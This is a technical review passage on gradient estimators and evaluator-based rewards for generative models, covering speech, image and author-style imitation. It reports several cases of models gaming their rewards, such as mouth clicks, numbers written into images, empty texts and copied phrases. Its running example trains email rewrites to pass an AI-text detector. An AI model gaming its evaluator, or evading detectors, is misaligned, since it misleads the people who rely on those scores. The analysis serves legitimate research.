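To estimate how the expected score changes with the mean of a Gaussian, the pathwise estimator averages $f'(x)$, the slope of the score at each sample. The score-function estimator averages $f(x)(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$ instead. It uses only the value of $f$, so it also works for discrete outputs such as tokens, where $f$ has no slope. Both estimates are correct on average, and according to Mohamed and colleagues they require the same order of computation.

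Score-function and pathwise gradient estimators differ in how noisy they are. The score-function estimator multiplies the whole score by the derivative of the log-probability, so every part of the score adds noise to every parameter's estimate, even parts that the parameter can't influence. If the score is a sum of $D$ terms, the variance can grow with $D^2$. A pathwise gradient includes only the routes by which a parameter affects the score. Its variance is at most the square of the evaluator's Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the score can change, however many parameters there are.

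The same bound explains why the pathwise gradient is sometimes the noisier of the two. In one example that Mohamed and colleagues plot, $x$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the score is $\cos(kx)$, which oscillates faster as $k$ grows. For $k = 0.5$, the variance of the estimated gradient for the mean works out at 0.04 for the pathwise estimator and 0.46 for the score-function estimator. For $k = 5$, the variances are 12.5 and 0.5, because the slope now ranges from −5 to 5 while the score stays between −1 and 1. A style encoder whose score jumps whenever a line break moves would resemble the case with $k = 5$, though this is theory for simple functions, not a measurement on text encoders.

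### Letting gradients pass through text

A sampled token is not a smooth function of the parameters, but a technique called Gumbel-Softmax replaces it with something that is. Let $\ell_v$ be the policy's log-probability for token $v$. For each token, draw a number $u_v$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise $g_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$. Choosing the token with the largest $\ell_v + g_v$ selects every token with exactly the probability that the policy gives it. All the randomness is now in $g_v$, separate from the parameters, but the choice of the largest value still jumps. Gumbel-Softmax smooths the jump by giving every token a weight:

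$$w_v = \frac{\exp\big((\ell_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{v'} \exp\big((\ell_{v'} + g_{v'})/\tau\big)}$$

Suppose an email can open with "Hi", "Hello" or "Dear", with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the noise values are 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3. "Hello" has the largest sum of log-probability and noise. At temperature $\tau = 1$, the weights are 0.32, 0.56 and 0.12, so the evaluator receives a blend of the three greetings. At $\tau = 0.1$, "Hello" has a weight of 0.997 and the input is almost a real token, but the gradient is close to zero for most draws and very large for a few. In the "hard" or "straight-through" version, the evaluator scores the chosen token while the gradient comes from the blend. Tejaswi and colleagues examined this mismatch.

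This technique is most developed in speech synthesis. In many current systems, a language model generates a sequence of speech tokens, and other networks turn them into sound. Sampled rewards are demanding to compute here. As *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) points out, the trainer has to synthesize each sample before scoring it, and the evaluator has to distinguish samples that differ mainly in rhythm and intonation.

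*Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) avoids synthesizing audio by training an evaluator that takes speech tokens as input. The method, DiffRO, selects tokens with Gumbel-Softmax and passes them to this evaluator, a speech recognizer. The reward is the recognizer's log-probability for the text the system was supposed to speak, and its gradient flows back into the policy. Because the evaluator takes the same tokens the policy produces, no vocabulary mismatch blocks the gradient.

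The experiment compared DiffRO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starting both from the same fine-tuned model. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, in this case one pair picked from five recordings per text. On English, the word error rate fell from 4.26% to 3.28% with DPO and to 2.57% with DiffRO. On a set of difficult Chinese sentences, it fell from 7.90% to 6.74% with DPO and to 5.83% with DiffRO. These errors were measured with recognizers not used for the training reward, so the gain is more than a rise in that reward. The experiment did not test DiffRO against the score-function estimator, because DPO does not use it and there was no run with GRPO or PPO, which do.

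Other speech systems use the same approach. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) combines DiffRO with a KL penalty. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) describes DiffRO with the hard version of Gumbel-Softmax, and *HPRO* (2026) uses the straight-through version for emotional speech, with rewards at three levels.

### Gradients and flawed evaluators

An accurate gradient is an advantage only if the evaluator is also accurate. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, credit DiffRO with avoiding the high variance of sampled policy gradients, but argue that its gradient amplifies any flaw in the evaluator. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that raises the score, even when that change exploits an error. When they trained a system with DiffRO to express emotions, it learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the emotion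 score but made the speech sound worse.

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the results on scales from 1 to 5. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DiffRO raised the rating for emotion from 3.52 to 3.65 but lowered naturalness from 3.72 to 3.61. The 95% confidence intervals for naturalness overlap, so the drop is less certain than the paper implies by calling it substantial. Wang and colleagues then kept the differentiable gradient and improved the evaluator. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 recordings with human emotion labels, softened those labels, mixed recordings together, and trained it against small perturbations designed to mislead it. With this evaluator, the ratings rose to 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness, so much of the problem came from the original evaluator. Whether the gradient made the problem worse is untested, because no run used the same flawed evaluator with sampled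 scores.

*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) treats its evaluators as black boxes even though they are differentiable. It trains a fast image generator, the student, to imitate a slow one, the teacher. On small images, the student turns noise into a picture in 8 steps, compared with the teacher's 256. The reward is the similarity between the two final pictures, as measured by image encoders.

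They give four reasons for not differentiating through the encoders:

- Memory: a pathwise gradient must store or recompute every generation step that it passes through, while the score-function estimator can process one step at a time.
- Credit: comparing sampled runs gives every step credit for the final image. A pathwise gradient that stops partway back to save memory gives the earliest steps none.
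- Generality: the same procedure accepts rewards that have no useful gradient.
- Exploitation: a pathwise gradient follows the encoder's own gradient in every sample, including directions that raise the score without improving the image. Policy optimization follows it only on average, the policy's randomness smooths it, and clipping limits each update.

They add that the black-box route is "not immune" to exploitation. In their experiments, the reward kept rising after the images had stopped improving, and when they continued a run past its planned length, the images developed artifacts that the encoders did not penalize. They therefore used a quality measure on held-out images to decide how long to train.

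Another point in the same paper also limits the exploitation argument. For the same random process, both estimators have the same expected gradient, so with enough samples both will lead the policy to exploit the same flaws in the evaluator. Text adds one difference, because black-box scoring gives the evaluator only texts that the policy actually wrote. The policy therefore can't be rewarded for a blend of "Hi" and "Hello" that the evaluator scores highly, but it can still be rewarded for an ordinary email that the evaluator overrates.

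Tighkhorshid and colleagues also compared the two routes using the same reward, starting model and number of training passes. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better.

| Images and reward | Black-box scores | Direct backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64, one encoder | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 21.72 ± 1.33 |
| ImageNet-64, four encoders | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 19.76 ± 0.24 |
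| COCO, one encoder | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 31.82 ± 0.24 |
| COCO, four encoders | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 29.56 ± 0.57 |

Black-box scoring had the lower average every time and used a similar number of GPU-hours, though with four encoders on ImageNet-64 the gap is smaller than the variation between the black-box runs. The pathwise runs also used a deterministic generation process and cut the backward pass short to fit in 80 GB of memory, so the table compares two whole procedures and doesn't isolate the estimator's effect. The result doesn't carry over directly to text, because the variance of the score-function estimator grows with the number of steps. These students generate an image in 5 or 8 steps, while an email takes hundreds, one for each token.

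### One training loop, many evaluators

Generality is the strongest of the four reasons because it follows from the mathematics. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, an early demonstration for images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, here 50. Each step draws the next, cleaner image from a normal distribution, so DDPO can compute the log-probability of every step. It treats these steps as a policy's decisions and multiplies their log-probability gradients by one score for the finished image.

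Black and colleagues used this procedure with very different evaluators. One measured the size of the image file after JPEG compression, and they rewarded first small files and then large ones. Another predicted aesthetic quality after being trained on 176,000 human ratings. A third used the vision-language model LLaVA to describe each image, and rewarded similarity between the description and the original prompt. LLaVA ran on a separate machine with eight GPUs while the image model trained on a different kind of processor, which was possible because only images and scores had to pass between them.

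Scoring without gradients makes it possible to train a model to produce images with small file sizes. Captions rarely mention file size, so prompting can't reliably produce small files, and a byte count has no useful derivative. Training on the count alone led the model to remove backgrounds and smooth what was left. The LLaVA reward also improved results on some prompts that the starting model never got right, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Training on such a prompt alone would provide almost no signal, but training on other animals and activities carried over to it. However, when prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the model learned to write something like the number in the picture, and LLaVA accepted it as correct.

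A small test compared DDPO, which doesn't use the aesthetic predictor's gradient, with universal guidance, which applies it each time it generates an image. On 50 images of a wolf, guidance raised the predicted quality from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO reached 6.63 after 20,000 calls to the predictor. Guidance took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for the model trained with DDPO. The test covered only one prompt, and the predictor that supplied the reward also measured the result.

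A reward can also combine different kinds of evaluators. Tighkhorshid and colleagues added the compressed file size to their encoder reward and changed nothing else in the procedure, although they illustrate the effect with only two prompts. An email reward could similarly include a rule that checks dates, a remote detector, a language model's rating and a predictor trained on human ratings. People could even supply ratings directly, but few projects could collect a thousand for every update. Replacing one evaluator with another needs no new derivation, but it changes what the policy learns, and a new evaluator whose scores vary more will have more influence on the total.

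### Calls, waiting and failures

Every sampled output has to go to every evaluator, and the number of calls grows quickly. Black and colleagues plotted their results against the number of calls because evaluation is often what limits training in practice. Consider an invented budget for the email model, with 64 prompts per step, 16 rewrites of each, 1,000 steps and three evaluators. If each call takes half a second and 100 calls can run at once, the totals are:

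| | One step | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites | 1,024 | 1.02 million |
| Calls to evaluators | 3,072 | 3.07 million |
| Waiting time | about 15 seconds | about 4.3 hours |

The waiting time is correct only if every call takes exactly half a second. If 1% of calls take 10 seconds, about 31 calls in each step will be slow, and the update can't start until the last one returns. A rate limit can cause even longer delays. If the detector accepts only 10 calls a second, its 1,024 calls take 102 seconds per step and more than 28 hours over the whole run, no matter how many calls the trainer can send at once.

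A trainer can run the style encoder and the content model locally, which leaves 1.02 million remote calls. The trainer can also take several gradient steps on each scored batch, as DDPO does, or generate the next batch while the evaluators score the current one. In both cases, some updates use texts from a slightly older policy, and clipping has to keep the difference between that policy and the current one small.

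Failed calls can do more damage than slow ones if the software records a missing score as zero. In the earlier group of four rewrites, with rewards of 0.62, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.35, the best rewrite had component scores of 0.70 for style and 0.40 and 0.76 for the other two. If the style call times out and counts as zero, the reward falls to 0.39 and the GRPO advantage changes from 1.2 to −0.7, so the update makes the best rewrite less likely. If timeouts mostly affect long texts, the policy will also learn to write shorter emails, although no evaluator was supposed to measure length.

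The trainer should therefore store a failure as a missing value and retry the call. If the retry also fails, it can leave the rewrite out of the group and compute the mean from the others. This doesn't penalize the long emails, but the policy learns nothing from them.

A remote service may also change its model mid-run without notice. If the new version adds 0.05 to every score, subtracting the group mean removes the change, as long as the same version scored the whole group. But a version that ranks texts differently changes what the policy is trained to do, and the reward curve may not show when this happened. Scoring a fixed set of texts at regular intervals would reveal such a change, but nobody could repeat the run exactly without the old version.

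Remote scoring also sends texts to another company. The drafts in this example come from real correspondence, so they and the million rewrites may contain names, prices or medical details. The people who wrote or received those emails may not have agreed to this. Replacing names with placeholders removes some of the information, but the detector then scores a different text from the one the policy wrote. A local evaluator avoids the transfer.

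### Random noise and systematic bias

Errors in the scores can slow training down or send it somewhere else. Suppose the returned score is

$$r(y) = r^*(y) + b(y) + \xi$$

Here $r^*$ is the true objective, $b(y)$ is an error that the evaluator repeats whenever it scores the same text, and $\xi$ is random noise with a mean of zero for every text. The expected value of the score-function estimate is then

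$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r^*(y)] + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[b(y)]$$

Random noise averages out over many samples, though it makes individual updates less reliable. The systematic error $b$ remains however many samples the trainer takes, so the policy also learns to increase it. For example, a detector has random noise if its score varies by 0.05 when it scores the same email twice. If it always overrates emails with spelling mistakes, it has a bias, and the policy can learn to misspell.

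Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied noise in evaluators that return only pass or fail. Their theory depends on the difference between two rates:

$$J = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good output}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad output})$$

With GRPO, the average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by $J/\sigma$, where $J$ is the pass rate of good outputs minus that of bad ones and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Good outputs become more common if $J$ is positive, and bad ones do if it is negative. Suppose half the rewrites are good and a detector passes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The difference in average advantage is then about 1.0, compared with 2.0 for a perfect detector, so learning is about half as fast.

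The slowdown grows towards the end of training. With a perfect evaluator, the theory predicts that the share of bad outputs eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time. If the evaluator sometimes rejects good outputs, the share falls only in proportion to $1/t$. Removing 99% of the remaining bad outputs then requires increasing the total training time 100-fold, compared with 10-fold for a perfect evaluator.

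Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code while randomly corrupting its test results. Accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests whether a trainer can correct such noise. In its experiments on mathematics problems, 10% of wrong answers passed and 20% of right answers failed. One correction replaces the returned reward $\tilde r$ with

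$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the share of wrong answers that pass and $\rho_1$ the share of right answers that fail. A pass then counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14, which gives right answers an average reward of exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. Averaged over six benchmarks, this method and a second one that uses only $\rho_1$ improved on training with uncorrected noise and came close to training with clean rewards. The formula only shifts and stretches the rewards, though, and GRPO's normalization cancels both if it comes afterwards. A trainer who wants to use the correction has to apply it at a point in the update where it survives.

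These corrections also need estimates of the error rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) extends the same idea from artificial noise to a vision-based judge that decides whether an agent has completed a task. Such a judge's errors may not be random. *RLNVR* (2025) notes that real-world feedback often has systematic biases and changes over time, whereas most methods assume noise with a mean of zero or a known limit.

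An evaluator that looks safe at the start can therefore become harmful during training. Suppose the detector passes 80% of good rewrites and 30% of bad ones overall, but 95% of bad rewrites with three sign-offs. At the start, emails with three sign-offs make up 1% of the bad rewrites, and $J$ is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, so the training signal seems useful. But these emails earn a higher average reward than the good rewrites, so training makes them more common. Once they make up nearly all the bad rewrites, $J$ is close to 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15. Rad and colleagues note that the two rates can drift during training, and that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. An error rate measured on the starting model's outputs may no longer hold for the trained model's.

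### Local surrogates

To reduce remote calls, a trainer can build a surrogate, a local model trained to reproduce the remote evaluator's scores. For the email model, the detector might score 50,000 rewrites, about 5% of the calls it would otherwise receive. A small network is then trained on those scores and does most of the remaining scoring. The network can also be differentiable, which lets the trainer use pathwise gradients even though the detector returns only numbers.

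A surrogate adds its own error to that of the original. If $s$ is the surrogate's score, $e$ the remote evaluator's score and $r^*$ the true objective, then

$$s - r^* = (s - e) + (e - r^*)$$

The two errors can partly cancel, but training favours outputs for which their sum is large and positive.

DiffRO's evaluator is a surrogate of this kind. Existing models labeled more than 13,000 hours of speech, and the evaluator learned to predict those labels from speech tokens. On standard tests, it had mixed results compared with established models that work from audio. It recognized 66.0% of emotions correctly, compared with 72.8% for the reference model, but its quality ratings correlated better with human ratings (0.65 compared with 0.61).

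Training exposed a much larger gap. To test whether the reward could control speech quality, Gao and colleagues set a target quality rating of 2 out of 5. Before training, the surrogate rated the speech tokens at 3.82 and an audio-based model rated the finished sound at 3.84. After training, the surrogate's rating had dropped to 2.20, but the audio-based rating was still 3.77. The policy had learned to produce noisy tokens, and the networks that turn tokens into sound had removed most of the noise. When the finished sound was converted back into tokens, the surrogate rated it at 3.47, so most of the gap arose because the surrogate had scored the policy's tokens instead of the finished sound.

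A surrogate for the email detector would take finished emails as input, which avoids that problem. But it would have been trained on the starting policy's rewrites, so its predictions would become less reliable as the policy's writing changes. To check for this, the trainer can send a random 1% of new rewrites, about 10 per step, to the real detector and compare the two scores. If the surrogate starts to score rewrites higher than the detector does, it needs further training on recent examples before the run continues.

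## Style encoders as a source of reward

No large collections of texts are labeled for stylistic similarity, so most style encoders learn from authorship. This approach assumes that texts by the same person share a style and texts by different people differ in style, as *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes.

### Learning style from authorship

Training often uses groups of three texts: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ by the same author, and a negative $n$ by someone else. The encoder $f$ turns each text into a vector, and a contrastive loss penalizes it unless the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least a margin $\alpha$:

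$$L = \max\big(0,\; \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2 + \alpha\big)$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice the difference between 1 and the cosine similarity. Suppose an email has a similarity of 0.80 to another email by the same person and 0.78 to an email by a colleague. The squared distances are 0.40 and 0.44, so with a margin of 0.1 the loss is 0.06. Training moves the person's two emails closer together and the colleague's email further away. If the first similarity stays at 0.80, the loss reaches zero when the second falls to 0.75.

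An encoder trained on enough authors can also compare texts by people who were not in its training data, so it can score emails by an ordinary person. LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) is a widely used encoder of this kind. According to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), one version was trained on more than 300 million Reddit comments by a million users. *Layered Insights* (2025) follows LUAR's training procedure, which samples 16 excerpts of 32 tokens from each author. LUAR combines the excerpts into a single vector. A 100-word email fills only about four of the 16 excerpts.

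LUAR's accuracy depends on where its training texts came from. *Layered Insights* trained separate versions on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, and counted how often each ranked the true author among the eight closest candidates. On Reddit, the Reddit version succeeded in 70% of cases and the Amazon version in 23%. On fan fiction, the Reddit version succeeded in 43%, compared with 55% for the version trained on fan fiction. An encoder trained on Reddit may work for emails, but a trainer would need to test it on emails before using it as a reward.

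### Keeping topic out of the score

An encoder can also tell authors apart by subject. If one person writes about cycling and another about tax, the encoder can achieve a low loss without learning anything about style. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes how to remedy this by drawing the different-author examples from the same conversation or domain. The encoder of Wegmann and colleagues, often called StyleCAV, uses this idea. Its positive examples are by the same author on another topic, and its negative examples are by another author on the same topic.

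However, forum and conversation labels are an imperfect guide to topic. Patel and colleagues show a StyleCAV training example in which the anchor and the positive both praise a Spider-Man game, while the negative complains that there is no Android version. The encoder could match the first two by topic alone. *Separating Style from Substance* (2024) tests two other controls, selecting same-author pairs that are hard to match and replacing content words with their parts of speech. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) cautions that completely separating style from topic may be impossible.

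StyleDistance controls content more directly by using artificial examples. Patel and colleagues chose 40 style features, such as active voice, contractions and emojis. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, one with the feature and one with less of it or none. In each triplet built from these pairs, the anchor and the positive share a feature but differ in content. In half the triplets, the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor without the feature, so matching by content gives the wrong answer. They trained the final encoder on equal parts artificial triplets and StyleCAV's original ones.

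STEL-or-Content tests whether an encoder gives more weight to style than to content. Each test has an anchor sentence and two candidates, one in the same style and the other a paraphrase of the anchor in a different style. The encoder passes if it places the candidate in the same style closer to the anchor. Random choice would pass half the time. StyleDistance passed 29% of the time, StyleCAV 22% and LUAR 3%. Even StyleDistance usually placed the paraphrase closer, although it passed 72% of the time when the styles were formal and informal. The test is deliberately difficult and uses single sentences, but its results suggest a risk for the email model. If the person's earlier emails are mostly about invoices, a rewrite may earn a higher style score because it mentions invoices.

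LUAR did poorly on this test, but it can still recognize authors. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) compared six encoders on Amazon reviews of about 700 words, with each author's reviews covering different product categories. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair. The best version of LUAR had an AUC of 0.961, while StyleCAV had the lowest of the six, at 0.876. LUAR can use every habit that identifies an author, including favorite subjects and phrases, and some of those habits are not style.

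### From similarity to reward

To turn an encoder into an evaluator, the trainer embeds some of the person's own texts, embeds the policy's output, and takes the cosine similarity between them:

$$r_{\text{style}}(y) = \cos\big(f(y),\, f(S)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of sample texts, which LUAR can combine into one vector. The calculation takes little compute, and the sample vector has to be produced only once.

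The same similarity score can mean different things under different encoders. For each encoder, Gupta and Ishihara found the threshold that best separated same-author from different-author pairs. The threshold was 0.735 for one version of LUAR and 0.879 for StyleCAV, so a cosine similarity of 0.75 counts as the same author under that version of LUAR but as different authors under StyleCAV. Calibration gives the scores meaning by comparing them with those of genuine texts.

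Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, calibrated LUAR on blog posts by 50 authors. With five posts combined into each vector, the average similarity was 0.756 for texts by the same author and 0.626 for texts by different authors. LUAR's AUC fell from 0.96 with five posts to 0.76 with one. This drop matters for training because the style encoder scores each rewrite separately, and a single email is often shorter than a blog post.

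Sawant then prompted a language model to imitate the same authors using four methods. The imitations' average similarity to the real authors was between 0.484 and 0.508, lower than the similarity between two unrelated human writers. LUAR still identified the target author well when it compared imitations with one another (AUC 0.918), but less well when it compared them with genuine posts (AUC 0.632). A style reward compares imitations with genuine posts, so its signal may be weak when training starts.

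The low starting point also affects how a trainer should use calibration. Suppose the trainer rescales the scores so that 0.626 becomes 0 and 0.756 becomes 1, and clips anything outside that range. Every imitation with a similarity of about 0.5 then gets a reward of 0, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. Without clipping, GRPO removes any shortfall the imitations share when it subtracts the group mean, and the remaining differences can still guide training.

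### Different encoders, different winners

If encoders measured the same property, they would rank outputs alike. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) scores the same outputs with three encoders, LUAR, StyleCAV and StyleDistance. The paper's own system, A3S, uses activation steering, which adds vectors to a language model's internal values while it writes. The vectors represent aspects of style such as tone and figurative language. The table shows scores for five of the systems on a task of rewriting Reddit posts in another user's style. TinyStyler uses its own small model, and the other four use Qwen3-4B. The style scores are rescaled cosines, so 0.5 means the encoder's vectors are at right angles.

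| System | LUAR | StyleCAV | StyleDistance | Overlap with sample text | Length relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.894 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| A3S | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.873 | 0.044 | 1.3 |
| Steering with one vector | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.862 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| STYLL (prompting with style descriptions) | 0.651 | 0.527 | 0.835 | 0.084 | 13.0 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.068 | 4.4 |

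Among the systems other than plain prompting, TinyStyler scores highest on StyleCAV and StyleDistance and lowest on LUAR. All three encoders rank the other three systems in the same order, so the disagreement is mainly about TinyStyler. TinyStyler learned to generate text from StyleCAV vectors, which may raise its StyleCAV score. Its outputs were also more than four times as long as the source texts, which gives an encoder more text to match. StyleDistance's agreement with StyleCAV is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of StyleDistance's training triplets came from StyleCAV's training data.

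Human readers agreed with LUAR's ranking, preferring A3S to TinyStyler in 61.6% of the 185 judgments that were not ties. The study used 70 of the shortest examples and compared only two systems, so it doesn't establish that LUAR is the better measure in general.

Sawant found even less agreement between measures of different kinds. Across 1,000 imitations, LUAR's scores correlated at 0.013 with a language model's ratings of style traits and at 0.026 with a comparison of common function words. Neither study tested whether measures agree within a group of outputs for the same prompt, and GRPO calculates advantages by comparing scores within such a group.

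Plain prompting beat A3S on all three encoders by copying heavily from the sample text, so Tran and colleagues excluded its scores from the comparison. Gupta and Ishihara found the same problem with Gemini 3 Pro, which seemed to be the best imitator of the six models they tested but reused sentences and phrases from the sample reviews far more than human authors reuse their own. These systems were not trained on encoder scores, but a policy trained on them could learn the same shortcut.

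### An early attempt with LUAR

Liu, Agarwal and May (2024), in *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite one Reddit user's posts in another user's style. The reward rose with the rewrite's similarity to the target author's style, as measured by LUAR, and fell with its similarity to the source author's. In preliminary runs with only these two terms, some models learned to produce empty or very short texts, so the researchers added a length penalty. With their settings, the penalty is 0.28 for a rewrite half as long as the source and about 0.65 for an almost empty one.

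With PPO training, LUAR placed 48% of authors' rewrites closer to the target than to the source, up from 32%. LUAR also supplied the reward. Similarity in meaning to the source fell from 0.754 to 0.729 because no part of the reward measured meaning.

The same paper includes human judgments, though for a different task and evaluator. The task was to make an English essay read as if its author had a different native language. LUAR identified native languages with only 0.53 accuracy, so a classifier with 0.71 accuracy supplied the reward. The best model learned from pairs of better and worse outputs, not from the score-function estimator. According to the classifier, training raised the share of essays that passed as the target group's and not the source group's from 30.0% to 66.2%. Human annotators chose the target style for 53.7% of the trained model's essays and 51.6% of the starting model's,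 a difference that was not statistically significant. They also rated the trained model significantly lower for preserving meaning. People find this kind of style judgment difficult, so the study could have missed a real improvement, but the human judgments don't support the large gain that the classifier measured.

### Training a style judge on novels

Liu and colleagues at the University of Birmingham built their own style encoder for imitating novelists. They began with four general embedding models and tested them on pairs of passages from novels. The first column of figures below shows how much higher same-author pairs scored on average than different-author pairs. The second shows this gap after fine-tuning.

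| Embedding model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 0.051 | 0.285 |
| GTE-large | 0.057 | 0.406 |
| ModernBERT | 0.070 | 0.306 |
| Nomic | 0.051 | 0.246 |

The fine-tuning data came from 978 books by 489 authors in four subject categories. To control topic, every pair came from a single category. Original passages from two books by the same author had a target similarity of 1, and passages by different authors had a target of 0. The researchers also wanted the reward to rise gradually as an imitation improved, so they created intermediate examples. They removed between 10% and 90% of the sentences from a passage and had a language model, GPT-oss-20B, write replacements. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the shares replaced in two passages, the target similarity is

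$$s = \big((1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)\big)^2$$

rounded to the nearest tenth. Two passages with 30% of their sentences replaced have a target of 0.7, and two with 50% replaced have a target of 0.3. Pairs with targets above 0.5 came from the same author and pairs below 0.5 from different authors. The formula is a rule of thumb, and no human readers checked whether the intermediate targets match perceived similarity.

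The researchers chose the fine-tuned GTE-large model as the judge. Fine-tuning considerably widened the gap between the model's same-author and different-author scores, but the paper gives conflicting numbers for how much. The appendix, which lists results by passage length, gives gaps of about 0.02 before fine-tuning and 0.22 to 0.31 after it, while a figure caption puts the largest gap at about 0.77. The paper also reports that the middle halves of the two sets of scores don't overlap, but this leaves out the highest and lowest quarters, where mistakes are most likely.

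### From the judge to a story writer

The story writer started as an 8-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on stories by a larger model, GPT-oss-120B, including imitations of four target novels, and used the style judge to filter these stories. They then trained a separate copy for each author with reinforcement learning, using groups of 16 stories and the Dr.GRPO loss. The reward was a weighted sum:

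$$r = 0.6\, r_{\text{style}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{content}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{complete}}$$

- The style reward was the judge's similarity between the story and a passage from the target novel.
- For content, a language model rated the writing and checked that the story followed the requested plot. The result ran from 0 to 0.9.
- Completeness depended on length and on ending with the line "THE END". Stories of 1,200 to 1,600 words received the full reward, and those under 500 words received none.

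In the appendix, the median similarity for 1,500-word passages is 0.33 for different authors and 0.68 for the same author. Raising similarity from 0.33 to 0.68 adds 0.21 to the total reward, more than twice as much as raising the content rating from 5 to 8. Choosing such weights is a general problem of aggregation.

Although the paper's summary describes a calibrated reward, training used the raw similarity. Calibration came afterwards, when the researchers reported results. They took $a$, the 25th percentile of different-author similarities, and $b$, the 75th percentile of same-author similarities, and converted each similarity $s$ to

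$$S_{\text{style}} = \min\Big(1,\, \max\Big(0,\, \frac{s-a}{b-a}\Big)\Big)$$

In the appendix, $a$ is 0.226 and $b$ is 0.816 for 1,500-word passages. A similarity of 0.50 therefore becomes 0.46, and anything above 0.816 becomes 1.

To set the KL penalty, the researchers tried coefficients of 0, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005 on the Twain model. With the two largest, reward improved little, the policy moved rapidly away from the reference model, and quality often deteriorated partway through the run. Smaller coefficients gave higher rewards and smoother training. A coefficient of 0.0005 gave the highest reward, slightly more than no penalty, and the researchers used it for all four authors. At this setting, the penalty lowers the reward by only 0.0015 for a story that is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The sweep covered only one author, and because the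 researchers chose the coefficient by reward, it doesn't show whether the higher reward came from better imitation or better exploitation of the judge.

### What the author scores show

The final test used plots held out from reinforcement learning. The four baselines were larger models that received only prompts. GPT-oss-120B scored highest of the four for every author, with or without sample passages, so the table uses it as the baseline throughout.

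| Target author | Trained 8B model | GPT-oss-120B, no sample passages | GPT-oss-120B, with sample passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.984 | 0.521 | 0.548 |
| Mark Twain | 0.962 | 0.663 | 0.731 |
| Thomas Hardy | 0.819 | 0.511 | 0.551 |
| Charles Dickens | 0.807 | 0.370 | 0.413 |

The trained models lead by a wide margin, but the same judge filtered their fine-tuning stories, supplied the reward and produced these scores. The baselines had no training on the judge's preferences. The comparison also leaves out the 8-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the filtered stories. No human readers assessed the results.

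As one check on validity, Liu and colleagues kept the Austen and Hardy test novels, *Pride and Prejudice* and *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*, out of the judge's training data. The judge therefore can't have memorized those two books, and the models' average score for them (0.90) is about the same as for the other two (0.88). The similar scores don't rule out exploitation, because a policy can learn what raises the judge's score whether or not the judge was trained on the novel.

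The trained models' scores on the calibrated scale are a reason for suspicion. With the appendix's values for 1,500-word passages, a typical pair of genuine passages by the same author scores about 0.77, and all four models average more than that. Sawant treats a score above the real author's as a sign that a measure is faulty. In that study, a language model judge found 54% of an author's listed traits in one method's imitations but only 43% in the author's own writing. The evidence against the novelist scores is less direct, because the two passages in each genuine pair came from different books, while each model imitated a single book. Two passages from *Pride and Prejudice* might also score above 0.77, which could be tested by scoring pairs from the same book.

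The researchers give two reasons the scores could be misleading. The judge began as a model for matching meaning, so its similarity scores may still partly reflect shared words and subject matter. They also used only 50 plots, which can encourage the policy to repeat structures that earn high rewards, such as similar openings. The content rating penalizes a story that contains the author's name or the book's title, but none of the three rewards checks for phrases copied from the novel. Measuring overlap with the novel, as Tran and colleagues did, would show whether copying contributed to the scores.

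## AI-text detectors as a source of reward

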